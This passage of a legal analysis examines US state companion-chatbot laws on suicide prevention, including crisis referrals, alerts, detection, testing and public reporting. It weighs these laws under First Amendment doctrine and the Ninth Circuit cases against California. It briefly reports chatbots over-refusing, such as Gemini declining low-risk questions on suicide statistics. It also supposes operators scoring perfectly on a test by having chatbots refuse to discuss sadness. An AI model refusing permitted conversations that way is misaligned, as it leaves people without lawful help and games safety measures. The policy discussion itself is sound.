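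Law firms disagree about when SB 243 took effect. Epstein Becker Green gives July 1, 2027 for the whole law, while Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) describes some duties as "taking effect immediately." The statute sets a start date, July 1, 2027, only for operators' annual reports. It has no urgency clause, so the other duties took effect under California's usual rule, on the January 1 after the governor signed it.

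California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it probably covers the general assistant in the late-night example, which can hold a long, sympathetic conversation. The law excludes bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. That exclusion probably doesn't apply to an assistant that both drafts work email and discusses its user's despair.

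New York's definition is narrower than California's. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) covers only companions that remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The law also excludes systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The operator of a general assistant would have a good chance of falling outside the law.

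Technology companies are trying to write chatbot rules that exempt key products, according to McQue (2026) in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*. A narrow definition of the chatbots covered restricts less lawful speech, which helps the state defend the law in court. But if a law exempts the assistants most people use, a challenger can question how serious the state is about preventing suicide. Adam Raine's parents, for example, blame his death on ChatGPT, a general assistant.

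California's enforcement clause also leaves open whether a single bad reply from a chatbot violates the law. SB 243 requires an operator to maintain a protocol, so an operator with a sound one has arguably complied even if its chatbot gives a bad reply. An injured user's lawyers would answer that a protocol that let the reply through was not one for "preventing" it. That reading would bring SB 243 close to strict liability for a chatbot's words, which would be hard to defend under *Smith v. California*.

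### Broader duties in the laws of 2026

In March 2026, Oregon and Washington passed companion chatbot laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Operators there must publish a protocol before offering a companion chatbot and use evidence-based or reasonable methods to detect suicidal thoughts, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) considers Washington's requirements more prescriptive than Oregon's or California's.

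Connecticut will require operators to respond using "clinical best practices and expertise," as quoted in Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. That standard could be hard for a company with no clinicians to meet. Hanson also notes that none of the recent laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation.

California's SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, adds a separate protocol for users under 18 from July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this risks serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct connection to 988 or a similar line, or do both. An operator that only provides the connection need not tell the parents at that stage, so the text is less strict than Lecher's report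 that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If the operator later learns that the child died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

### The duty to have a protocol

Taken alone, a duty to have a protocol looks like a rule about conduct. The operator can write a procedure, build a detector and assign staff without telling users anything. A state would compare the protocol to a swimming pool's rescue plan and ask for rational-basis review.

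In an April 2025 letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of California's SB 243, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued that requiring a protocol for suicidal statements regulates speech by its content and must satisfy strict scrutiny. EFF accepted that the state probably has a compelling interest in preventing suicide. But it objected that nobody could tell what counted as a sufficient protocol, especially since the bill required steps "including, but not limited to" a referral.

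*Chiles* gives EFF some support because a crisis protocol responds to words, unlike a rescue plan for a drowning swimmer. Still, requiring an operator to notice certain words is different from forbidding or dictating speech. Apart from requiring a referral, New York's law lets the operator decide how to respond to what it notices. The state would probably win if a court reviewed the bare duty under intermediate scrutiny.

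The vagueness objection is stronger in California than in New York. California's open wording lets an operator design its own response but leaves it unsure what the law requires, and any injured user can sue if the operator gets it wrong. New York reduces that risk by requiring only "reasonable efforts" (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025) and by leaving enforcement to one public official.

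California's duty to publish details of the protocol raises a smaller problem because it requires a factual statement about the operator's own service. Under *Volokh v. James*, New York could require social networks to make a similar disclosure about their content moderation policies. An operator might worry that publishing too much detail would teach users to evade its detector, but the statute does not specify how much to publish.

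The committee acknowledged in its analysis that the bill "implicates free speech principles" and described the possible tests without choosing one. SB 243's author, Senator Steve Padilla, defended the bill by citing Sewell Setzer's death and expert warnings that companion chatbots are especially addictive and isolating for children. That is good evidence of a compelling interest, but it concerns children more than the adults whom the protocol clause also covers.

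### The duty to show a crisis-line number

A referral rule compels speech. The Setzer case shows why such a rule is useful. According to a news report that the committee quoted, Setzer once told the Daenerys character that he sometimes thought about killing himself. The character told him not to talk like that and said it would die if it lost him. A ban on encouraging suicide would not have covered this reply. A referral rule would have required the operator to offer him a crisis line then, even if a detector later missed the ambiguity of their last exchange.

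The operator's best argument, which comes from *NIFLA*, is that the state is making a private company advertise someone else's service when a user raises a particular subject. The referral rule might therefore face strict scrutiny if *Zauderer* does not apply.

The state can answer that California's clinics had to give their notice to every client regardless of need, whereas a chatbot gives a referral only to someone who seems to need it. This trigger makes the rule content-based, but it also keeps the rule narrow. The rule doesn't otherwise restrict what the chatbot can say, so it might qualify for the less strict review that Justice Kagan contemplated for viewpoint-neutral rules.

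The statutes also leave operators some choice of which crisis service to name. Both accept a crisis text line instead of a hotline, and New York also accepts "other appropriate crisis services." Some mental health advocates distrust crisis lines because counselors may send emergency responders without a caller's consent. An operator who objects to one service could name another, which makes it harder to argue that the state is imposing an opinion.

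Timing is a more serious conflict. New York requires the referral "upon detection," while California requires it "if" the user expresses suicidal thoughts. California therefore gives operators slightly more freedom to have a chatbot listen before it mentions a hotline. In either state, a court is likely to uphold a requirement to show a short referral alongside the chatbot's reply.

### A banner or the character's own words

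Both statutes require a "notification," so an operator can put the crisis number in a banner outside the conversation instead of having the Daenerys character say it.

That choice helps the states. In *Hurley*, the parade organizers won because the state had forced them to include a message that altered their own. A banner alters the character's story much less, since users can see that it is a separate safety notice. The banner also resembles the signature drive in *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), where the Supreme Court let California require a shopping center to admit students collecting signatures, and the owner could post a sign disavowing their message.

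Courts have not settled whether model output is protected speech, which complicates the comparison. If a court decided that the model's replies are nobody's speech, a state would have more freedom to dictate them than to dictate the banner, which employees write. If both are protected, a rule dictating the reply intrudes further, because it affects the developer's design and the conversation the user chose. Under strict scrutiny, the banner would also be an obvious less restrictive alternative.

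A state that required the chatbot's character to give the referral in its own words would have to show that users ignore banners, or that a trusted character is better at persuading them to call a crisis line. That may be true, but the state would then be arguing for using the chatbot's relationship with the user to persuade, the power many legislators distrust.

### The duty to withhold or end a topic

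California's statute comes close to imposing a duty to withhold content, which would restrict speech directly. An earlier version required a protocol for "addressing" suicidal thoughts that a user expressed. The enacted version instead requires a protocol for "preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content." Read literally, that phrase could cover a summary of *Anna Karenina* or an honest answer to someone whose brother killed himself.

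Courts often treat a change of wording as deliberate, which would support the literal reading, that chatbots must not discuss suicide at all. But the clause lists a crisis referral as one means of preventing suicide content, and a referral does not stop a chatbot from discussing suicide. The list makes more sense if the legislature meant content that could lead a vulnerable user toward suicide. A judge who wanted to save the statute could limit it to content that encourages suicide or gives instructions for it.

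Even this narrower reading raises a problem, because a rule against encouraging suicide is probably viewpoint-based under *Chiles*. A rule against all suicide content would avoid that problem but cover far more harmless speech. For children, Adam's Law requires operators to reduce the risk of statements that promote suicide or self-harm, which raises the same viewpoint problem. A state would probably be safest targeting instructions given to a particular suicidal person. Minnesota could still punish such instructions after *Melchert-Dinkel*, and a rule can describe them without mentioning any opinion.

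When users are adults, the operator's best argument is their right to hear the answer. The state would reply that caution is justified because a companion chatbot cannot judge when such talk is safe. That reply might support withholding details about methods, but it gives little support for refusing to discuss despair, which could leave the adult in the late-night example with no conversation.

Ending the conversation is even harder to justify. A New York bill, S 5668, would shut down certain companion chatbots for 24 hours after possible self-harm is detected. FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* opposes the bill, compares such measures to social media laws that courts have blocked, and argues that both developers and users have rights in these exchanges. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, even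 though the state was trying to protect children. A 24-hour lockout is shorter, but lawful speech would trigger it, and it would apply to people who had committed no crime. Users who wanted to keep talking would also learn to hide suicidal thoughts.

FIRE objected to a clause in an earlier version of SB 243 that covered undefined "rewarding" chat features. The enacted statute has no such clause, so that specific objection no longer applies.

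### The duty to alert a human

Requiring an operator to send an alert technically compels speech, but courts would more likely treat the requirement as part of a duty to act in an emergency, like the laws that make teachers report suspected child abuse. The main burden falls on users, who may stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to contact their parents or the police.

That burden depends on who receives the alert. An employee who reviews a flagged conversation learns something private but may do nothing with it. A parent can take away a phone or offer help, but may also be the person the child fears. A police officer can enter a home and take someone to a hospital against their will. A court could reasonably uphold a requirement to alert employees under intermediate scrutiny and reject a general requirement to alert police about adults.

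*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) offers one possible test. California had required charities to report their major donors to the state. The Supreme Court held that a compelled disclosure that might discourage people from associating must be narrowly tailored, though it need not be the least restrictive option. California lost because it collected donor names from tens of thousands of charities but seldom used them to investigate fraud. A rule that sent the police every conversation a detector flagged would have a similar weakness.

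The state's best argument is that therapists already have a duty of this kind under *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient at a university clinic told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but let him go. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this might mean warning the person at risk, calling the police or taking some other step.

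*Tarasoff* supports alerts about threats to other people much better than alerts about suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), parents sued a psychiatrist who had not told them that their daughter was suicidal. A California appeals court refused to extend the duty to warn to cases where the only risk is self-harm, reasoning that confidentiality should give way only when a patient endangers others. The psychiatrist might still have a duty to take other preventive measures as part of the patient's care.

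Ten years later, the California Supreme Court considered the duties of unlicensed counselors in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). A young man had killed himself after talking with his pastors, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The court held that the pastors had no such duty, partly because the threat of lawsuits might discourage people from offering help.

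SB 243 therefore requires more of a chatbot operator than California's judges required of a pastor. A legislature can create duties that judges have declined to create, but it cannot easily claim a long tradition behind them, and tradition mattered in *Chiles*. The *Tarasoff* duty was also workable because a therapist knows the patient's name and history and assesses one person at a time, whereas an operator may know only an email address and must rely on software to sort through millions of conversations.

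Adam's Law avoids some of these problems. It applies only to children and requires a credible and imminent threat. The operator must tell the child about any parental alert, and can offer direct access to a crisis line instead of sending one. In a California State Senate press release, the Raines called the law "a serious and much needed step forward." Letting operators choose between an alert and a crisis line also helps the law in court, because an operator that objects to informing on its users does not have to do so before a child has been hurt.

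### How well chatbots recognize suicidal intent

If a court applies strict or intermediate scrutiny, much depends on whether operators can tell who is in danger. Hanson knows of no method that predicts suicidal intent accurately and at scale outside clinical settings. Pilot studies have found that language models respond well when users state an intention to kill themselves but respond inconsistently to vaguer statements. In one test, a user said they had been wondering about death lately and had no idea how or when it would happen. The model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

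The adult in the late-night example falls in the same difficult middle range because they said that life is no longer worth living but didn't mention a plan. A protocol that responded only to explicit intent would miss this message, but a more sensitive one would also respond to people who were tired, quoting a song or thinking about philosophy.

A larger test, published in 2025 by Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organization RAND, found a similar problem with questions of intermediate risk. They had 13 clinicians rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for 9,000 replies in all. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions that clinicians considered riskiest, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones. Between those extremes, the replies did not reliably follow the clinicians' ratings. Gemini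 often declined even low-risk questions, such as requests for suicide statistics. The test used single questions, so it shows little about long conversations like Adam Raine's, and companies have since replaced the models.

Developers can improve these results. In October 2025, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It met the company's standards 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. A state could cite this to show that better protocols are feasible, while an operator could cite it to show that companies improve without being forced. OpenAI set the standards and used automated grading, so the figures are not an independent measure of safety.

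Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when few users are in danger. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 150 in every 100,000, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 100,000 users, a detector that recognized 90 percent of these people and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of everyone else would flag 135 people who had shown such signs and about 1,000 who had not. Nearly nine out of ten flags would be wrong. These error rates are hypothetical, and some of the wrongly flagged users might welcome help anyway, but a detector accurate enough for showing a banner may not be accurate enough for deciding when to send the police.

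Detection also raises privacy concerns because an operator has to infer users' mental health from what they write. Hanson points out that Washington's and Connecticut's privacy laws restrict the use of such inferences. Operators that keep conversations to prove they complied with one law may therefore create problems under another.

### Whether referrals help

Few studies have measured what happens after an app shows someone a crisis number. One of the most relevant is a 2019 trial by Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock on Koko, a mental health app that referred users to crisis services when software identified their posts as suggesting a crisis. Only 21.8 percent said they were very likely to use the referral. Common reasons for not using it were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

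The researchers also randomly assigned some users to a short exercise that addressed their reasons for not seeking help. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, the exercise increased the use of crisis services by 23 percent. Fewer than half of the participants answered, so the true effect could be different. The result suggests that a phone number alone is a weak intervention and that a brief conversation can strengthen it. A chatbot is well suited to such a conversation, but a state that dictated one would be requiring the chatbot to persuade users, which is much harder to defend than requiring it to state a fact.

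Publicity for a crisis line may save lives. In 2017 the rapper Logic released a song named after the phone number of the national suicide prevention line. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues estimated in 2021 that, during the 34 days when the song got the most attention, the line received 9,915 more calls than expected and 245 fewer people died by suicide. The study could not prove that the song was the cause, and any effect may have come partly from the hopeful story it told about someone who called.

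This study supports both the state's belief that telling people about a crisis line can help and the operator's argument from *NIFLA* that the state could publicize the line itself. The evidence is probably enough for the state under *Central Hudson*, but a court applying strict scrutiny might ask for an experiment comparing conversations with and without a referral.

### What a false alarm costs

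A detector cannot always distinguish someone in danger from someone who is only talking about death. A widow might write that she wishes she had gone with her husband. A student might ask why Ophelia drowned. Someone who recovered years ago might describe an old suicide attempt while deciding what to tell a new partner. Even on a careful reading, California's referral requirement could cover that last user, because it applies when a user expresses "self-harm" and does not exclude past self-harm.

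If the operator responds with a banner, each person is briefly interrupted and may feel misunderstood. If the chatbot refuses to continue, the student cannot finish an assignment and the widow cannot keep talking about her grief. If the operator alerts someone, the person who recovered may have to explain to a police officer or a parent something they had chosen to keep private.

A mistaken flag can therefore be tolerable under a referral rule but unconstitutional under a withholding rule. The state could admit that most flags are wrong and still defend a referral rule by showing that the burden is small. If the rule requires withholding, however, every mistaken flag deprives a user of lawful speech, and the state would have to explain why a banner alone was not enough.

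Missed cases should do less damage to the state's defense of the law. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), one of the few cases in which a speech restriction survived strict scrutiny, the Supreme Court said that a state need not address every aspect of a problem at once. A referral that reaches only people who speak plainly about suicide still reaches some of those at greatest risk.

### Why nobody has challenged the protocols

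No company or trade group appears to have brought a direct First Amendment challenge to SB 243 or New York's companion law by early December 2026. NetChoice has challenged mental health labels on social media in several states, but not these protocols.

Procedure explains some of this in California, where SB 243 names no official to enforce it. But the state's unfair competition law lets public prosecutors sue over unlawful business practices, so a challenger could probably sue those prosecutors. In New York, the attorney general is an obvious defendant, and Governor Hochul reminded companies of the law in an open letter in November 2025 (WSHU, *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots*, 2025).

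A better explanation is that large operators already show crisis numbers and have little to gain from suing. A company that challenged the referral duty would have to argue publicly against giving suicidal people a hotline number. According to Lecher, OpenAI supported Adam's Law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools."

The first ruling may therefore come from a suit for damages. If Google raised a First Amendment defense to the companion-law claim in *Emma v. Google*, the court could read the clause on suicide content to cover only encouragement and instructions. It could also refuse to apply that clause and keep the referral duty in force under the statute's severability clause.

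## Testing, risk assessment and public reporting: three cases against California

A crisis protocol can fail in actual conversations, so some states also want operators to test their chatbots, assess the risks and report what they find. These duties need not change what the chatbot tells users. But a reporting duty requires the company itself to speak, and companies have challenged California's reporting laws in three suits against the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. California lost two of them in the Ninth Circuit in 2024. In the third, over AI training data, its law remains in force while the same court considers an appeal.

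### X Corp. v. Bonta: reports on content moderation

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million to report on their terms of service to the attorney general twice a year. Each company had to state whether its terms defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and provide any definitions. It also had to describe its policies on each subject and report how many posts it had flagged and removed, by category. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day.

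X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued in September 2023. A trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in September 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) accepted that a platform's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, but wrote that its opinions about what counts as hate speech are not. He also wrote that the law would make companies describe their practices in the required reports "in language prescribed by the State."

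California called the law a transparency measure. Smith asked, "transparency into what?" A report might reveal whether a company considers posts about election fraud to be misinformation. If a state could require such disclosures just because consumers might find them useful, he reasoned, it could also make a platform disclose its managers' political affiliations. California pointed out that companies had to report only policies they already had. Smith thought this made little difference, because even a company with no definition of hate speech would have to reveal that choice.

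The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the law could pass that test. Smith suggested that the state might have asked companies whether they moderated certain kinds of speech without making them define those kinds, though he did not promise that such a law would survive.

The court blocked the requirement to report statistics along with the one to report definitions, which matters for chatbots. AB 587 required companies to sort figures such as the number of posts removed into contested categories, so reporting them involved more than stating plain facts. The court did not decide whether California could require companies to submit their terms of service and explain how they enforce them. California settled the case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the blocked provisions.

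### NetChoice v. Bonta: assessments of harm to children

The same three judges had decided NetChoice's suit over California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act 19 days before *X Corp.* The act covers online businesses whose services children are likely to use. Before offering children a new service, a business had to assess in writing whether its data practices put them at risk. The assessment had to address eight questions, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content." The business then had to plan how to reduce those risks before children gained access. Violations could cost $2,500 per child, or $7,500 if intentional.

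California argued that the assessments were confidential and merely encouraged businesses to think ahead. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Smith (2024) answered that a law can compel speech even if only the government will read it. He also rejected the state's claim that a business could estimate the risk without expressing a view on what is harmful. California's example was a student who researches eating disorders for school and then sees more material on the subject. To judge whether that is a risk, the business has to form an opinion about which material on eating disorders is harmful. It then had to act on that opinion by limiting what children saw, which Smith thought made the business a censor for the state.

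Smith applied strict scrutiny here too. He quoted a brief from the American Civil Liberties Union listing what a cautious company might classify as potentially harmful, including online mental health resources, reporting about teen suicide, and teenagers' own posts about a death in the family. Anyone who assessed a chatbot for signs of distress would come across the same material. Smith suggested that California could instead encourage voluntary content filters, educate parents, or define risky product designs without referring to content.

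The court upheld the injunction against the assessments and the provisions tied to them. It sent most of the act's other rules, including a ban on manipulative designs known as "dark patterns," back to the trial judge because nobody had examined the full range of the rules' applications. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted NetChoice a second preliminary injunction in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025).

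Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, predicted that the ruling would help invalidate laws requiring risk assessments for AI as well, but the opinion is narrower. Smith objected to making companies measure the risk that children would see disfavored speech. He wrote that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk "might not create a problem." He also contrasted the assessments with a California privacy rule that makes large data businesses count requests to delete or correct personal information. A footnote leaves open whether California could require a more limited assessment of features that keep children online longer.

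### xAI v. Bonta: summaries of training data

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training data. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and whether and why the developer cleaned or altered it. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline.

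Judge Bernal refused in March 2026 to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) gives his reasons for treating the summaries as commercial speech. He reasoned that they help people choose between competing models, even though they do not advertise anything. Someone with medical questions, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to look for bias and influence its model's answers. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this and noted that the language about bias came from a labor federation that had backed the bill.

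xAI has done worse in court than X Corp. largely because AB 2013 requires a developer to disclose what went into its product, while AB 587 required a platform to disclose its views on extremism.

Bernal applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*, which gave xAI more grounds to challenge the law. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the summaries. But he noted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest, and that evidence could still show that the summaries were of little use or that the law was too broad. He therefore warned that xAI had a real chance of winning later.

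The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026 and had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Meanwhile, Bernal has paused the case in his own court. xAI wants the appeals court to apply strict scrutiny and says that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. California describes the summaries as factual product disclosures. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a fair question because the law's list of topics is open-ended.

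Some free speech advocates support California. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes its brief, which argues that governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also supports California, for a safety reason. Its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* says that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical or biological weapons, and that without disclosure, outsiders cannot check whether a developer has removed it. A state could make the same argument about web pages that describe methods of suicide. Whether a developer removed them is a factual question, even if people disagree about whether it should have.

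### Facts about a product and opinions about harm

The three cases suggest that a state is fairly safe legally when it asks a company for facts about a product, but runs into legal trouble when it asks the company to judge a contested harm in the state's own terms. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, connect the disclosure to the product, and avoid making businesses adopt the government's framing of a disputed issue.

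A fourth case mostly fits this pattern. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). The court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It held that a duty to report climate-related financial risk was probably unconstitutional, which makes sense if a forecast of risk is closer to an opinion. But it reached the same conclusion about a duty to report emissions from sources a company does not own or control, such as its suppliers. Those emissions are quantities too, so a state cannot assume a reporting requirement will be upheld just because the answer is a number.

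A chatbot company states a fact when it reports "We displayed the 988 number 4,000 times last year" and an opinion when it reports "Our chatbot poses a moderate risk to lonely adults." The statement "3 percent of our replies to suicidal users were inappropriate" is harder to classify, because it looks like a measurement but depends on somebody's idea of an appropriate reply. If the chatbot agreed with the adult in the late-night example that life can feel unbearable and asked what had happened, one reviewer might call the reply warm and another might call it unsafe. Reviewers would seldom disagree about whether a reply included a crisis number or named a lethal dose.

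These precedents will carry the most weight in the Ninth Circuit, which includes five of the twelve states with companion chatbot laws (California, Hawaii, Idaho, Oregon and Washington). Federal judges in New York follow the Second Circuit, which was more willing in *Volokh v. James* to treat a report on content moderation as commercial speech.

### Four versions of a testing duty

Suppose a state wants every operator to test its model before release on 1,000 messages like the one in the late-night example. It could write that duty in four ways.

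| Duty | Does it compel the operator to speak? | Does it influence the chatbot's replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test and keep the records | Only if the records must contain an opinion | No |
| Meet a set pass mark | Not necessarily | Yes, directly |
| Report the results privately to a regulator | Yes | Only if the regulator applies pressure |
| Publish the results | Yes | Only if public criticism has an effect |

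When an operator tests its own model, staff send it messages and save the replies. This has no audience and is not much different from ordinary bookkeeping. Compelled speech normally begins when the operator must report to the regulator, but *NetChoice* shows that it can begin sooner. If the records must include a written conclusion about how harmful the replies are, the law compels speech as soon as an employee has to write that conclusion, even if nobody outside the company ever reads it.

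A pass mark can restrict speech more than the other versions, even though it may not require the operator to say anything. Suppose a law requires 95 percent of a model's replies to be "supportive and safe." An operator whose model scores 80 percent has to retrain it until it gives more of the answers the state prefers. The state could get much the same result by listing forbidden replies in a statute, so a court should treat such a pass mark as a content-based rule. If graders failed any reply agreeing that some lives are not worth living, the pass mark would also favor a viewpoint, with the consequences described in *Chiles*.

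A state that forbade a model's release until it passed a test would also be blocking speech in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system that required film exhibitors to get a censorship board's approval, because it lacked safeguards such as prompt review by a court. Operators could also get a perfect score on a test that counted only dangerous replies by making their chatbots refuse to discuss sadness, which would deprive despairing adults of those conversations.

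Some pass marks avoid these difficulties because they measure whether a required feature works, rather than the quality of the reply. Such a mark is about as easy to defend as the requirement itself. If a state may require a crisis banner when a user describes a plan for suicide, it can presumably require the banner to appear in 95 percent of test conversations. It could set a similar mark for an age check or for a system that hands users over to a human.

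Reporting privately to a regulator spares the operator some embarrassment, but the state then can't argue that the reports help customers choose a product. That was Bernal's reason for considering the training-data summaries commercial speech. In *NetChoice*, Smith also observed that confidentiality might reduce the burden on companies while making the law less effective at informing the public. A state that wanted private reports would do better to keep them factual and rely on Smith's favorable comments about counting privacy requests.

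Publishing the results makes them easier to describe as consumer information, but it also exposes the operator to criticism. The court in *X Corp.* considered that public reports could pressure companies to change their policies. An operator with a worse published score than its rivals might likewise make its chatbot more cautious than it thinks wise. Bernal was less troubled by this pressure and wrote that consumers are entitled to choose a model by whatever criteria they like. Under *Central Hudson*, the operator could still object to the amount of detail. For example, if a state published the 1,000 test messages, developers could more easily train their models to pass that test, so a summary of the results would serve the public better and require less of the operator.

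### SB 243's annual reports

California's SB 243 already combines reporting to a regulator with publication. From July 1, 2027, the version that the California Legislature enacted in 2025 requires operators to report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state health department. They must report:

- how many times they issued a crisis referral in the previous calendar year
- their protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to" suicidal ideation by users
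- their protocols to prohibit chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions

The office must post data from the reports on its website. The reports may not contain personal information about users.

The requirement to report the number of referrals should be easy to defend, because the number records something the operator's own software did. It closely resembles the count of privacy requests that the Ninth Circuit contrasted with opinions the state may not compel. Unlike AB 587, the requirement does not make anyone classify a post as racist or extremist.

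The number of referrals may not be very informative, though. An operator that reports 50,000 referrals might have many suicidal users, an oversensitive detector, or a large audience. The statute does not require operators to report their total number of users or conversations, so the public could not compare operators. The report may include "only the information listed," which protects privacy but seems to leave no room for an explanation, although an operator could publish one elsewhere. Under *Central Hudson*, an operator could argue that a figure nobody can interpret does not directly advance suicide prevention. The state could reply that a change in one operator's figures from year to year might alert officials to a problem.

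A description of how the operator detects and responds to suicidal users is also mostly factual. It resembles the explanations of enforcement methods on which the Ninth Circuit did not rule in *X Corp.* It is unclear what an operator would "remove" from a private conversation.

The item on prohibited responses is the most vulnerable. It assumes that a responsible operator forbids its chatbot to discuss suicide, which many people who work in suicide prevention would dispute. An operator that permits careful discussion would have to report that it has no such prohibition, and the state would publish that. California could respond that operators have to report only the policies they already have, but the same argument failed for AB 587. SB 243 is less intrusive than AB 587 because operators can describe their procedures in their own words and need not define anything. If a court struck down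 this item, it could use the statute's severability clause to keep the requirement to report the number of referrals.

SB 243 also requires operators to measure suicidal ideation using "evidence-based methods," but it does not define the phrase or set a required level of accuracy. This requirement is easier to defend than a minimum score for chatbot replies because it governs how operators collect data. However, the evidence on detecting suicidal intent at scale is weak, so it is hard to know which methods qualify.

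### Independent audits

The risk assessments and independent child safety audits in California's SB 1119 are closer to the requirement at issue in *NetChoice*, and their First Amendment risk depends largely on what operators must assess. An operator can check whether its age check works, whether parents can find the controls, and how often a crisis banner fails to appear without expressing an opinion on a contested subject. If it must estimate the risk that a child will encounter harmful statements about suicide and then reduce that risk, its lawyers can argue against the requirement in almost the same words the Ninth Circuit used.

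California's one good answer is that a chatbot operator would assess its own product, while social media companies had to judge what other people had posted. The operator's assessment therefore looks more like information about goods for sale. But Smith objected to compelled opinions about speech-based harm in general and mentioned third parties' posts as one example, so the difference may not be enough.

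Using an outside auditor solves part of the problem because the auditor chose this work and gives its own opinion, which the operator does not have to endorse. The operator must still open its records and pay the auditor, as companies do for financial audits. An audit to verify that the operator ran its tests and reported the results accurately would raise few First Amendment concerns.

The risk is greater if the operator cannot offer a chatbot until the auditor certifies that it is safe for children. The state would then be requiring chatbots to meet a standard while letting a private firm decide what that standard means. An auditor worried about its reputation might reject a chatbot that talked frankly with a grieving teenager.

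Utah avoids some of this because filing a safety policy for a therapy chatbot gives the supplier a legal defense, but refusing to file one is not itself a violation. California argued that its law also offered an incentive, because businesses that assessed risks to children got 90 days to correct other violations. That argument failed because the statute required the assessments.

### Whether a chatbot can be tested like a car

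The states' strongest reply is that governments routinely make companies test products and keep records. Carmakers crash-test cars, drug companies run trials and report side effects, and food companies log refrigerator temperatures. These rules all require companies to record information, but courts do not normally apply strict scrutiny to them, and little safety regulation would survive if they did.

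A state can add that chatbots need testing more than books do. An editor reads a novel before it goes on sale, but nobody has read a chatbot's reply to a despairing adult before it appears on screen. Testing is the main way an operator can learn in advance what its chatbot tends to write.

This argument is convincing as a defense of the duty to run tests and keep the results, but less so as a defense of the standard a state uses to judge those results. A crash test measures the force on a dummy, and people can recognize a broken neck as harmful without judging any ideas. A chatbot's replies affect the user through their meaning, so testing them usually requires someone to decide which messages are acceptable.

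A state might try to avoid that decision by measuring users instead, as the Therabot trial did with depression scores. A duty to keep the results would be fairly easy to defend because they would be facts. But if the state banned any chatbot whose users became sadder, it would be restricting words because of their emotional effect on readers. A state could hardly keep a novel off the market until a trial showed that it did not depress people. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), which concerned protest signs outside embassies, the Supreme Court treated justifications based on speech's emotional effect on its audience as content-based.

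If courts decided that a chatbot's output is not speech, the comparison with cars would be much stronger, and a state could require chatbot replies to pass a test, as it does for brakes. The state would still have to defend the duty to write assessments under the First Amendment, because employees write them. That defense would be easier, since the state could argue that it was asking about a defective product rather than disfavored speech.

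Even if output is protected, a state could measure how often a chatbot breaks its operator's own published rules. If an operator promises that its assistant will not describe suicide methods and will show a crisis number, a test can count the failures, much as a regulator checks whether a car gets its advertised mileage. This approach still carries some risk under *X Corp.*, because the statistics blocked there also showed how companies had applied their own policies, but the state could reduce that risk by using the operator's categories. An operator with weak rules would score well, but publishing the rules beside the score would at least let customers see why.

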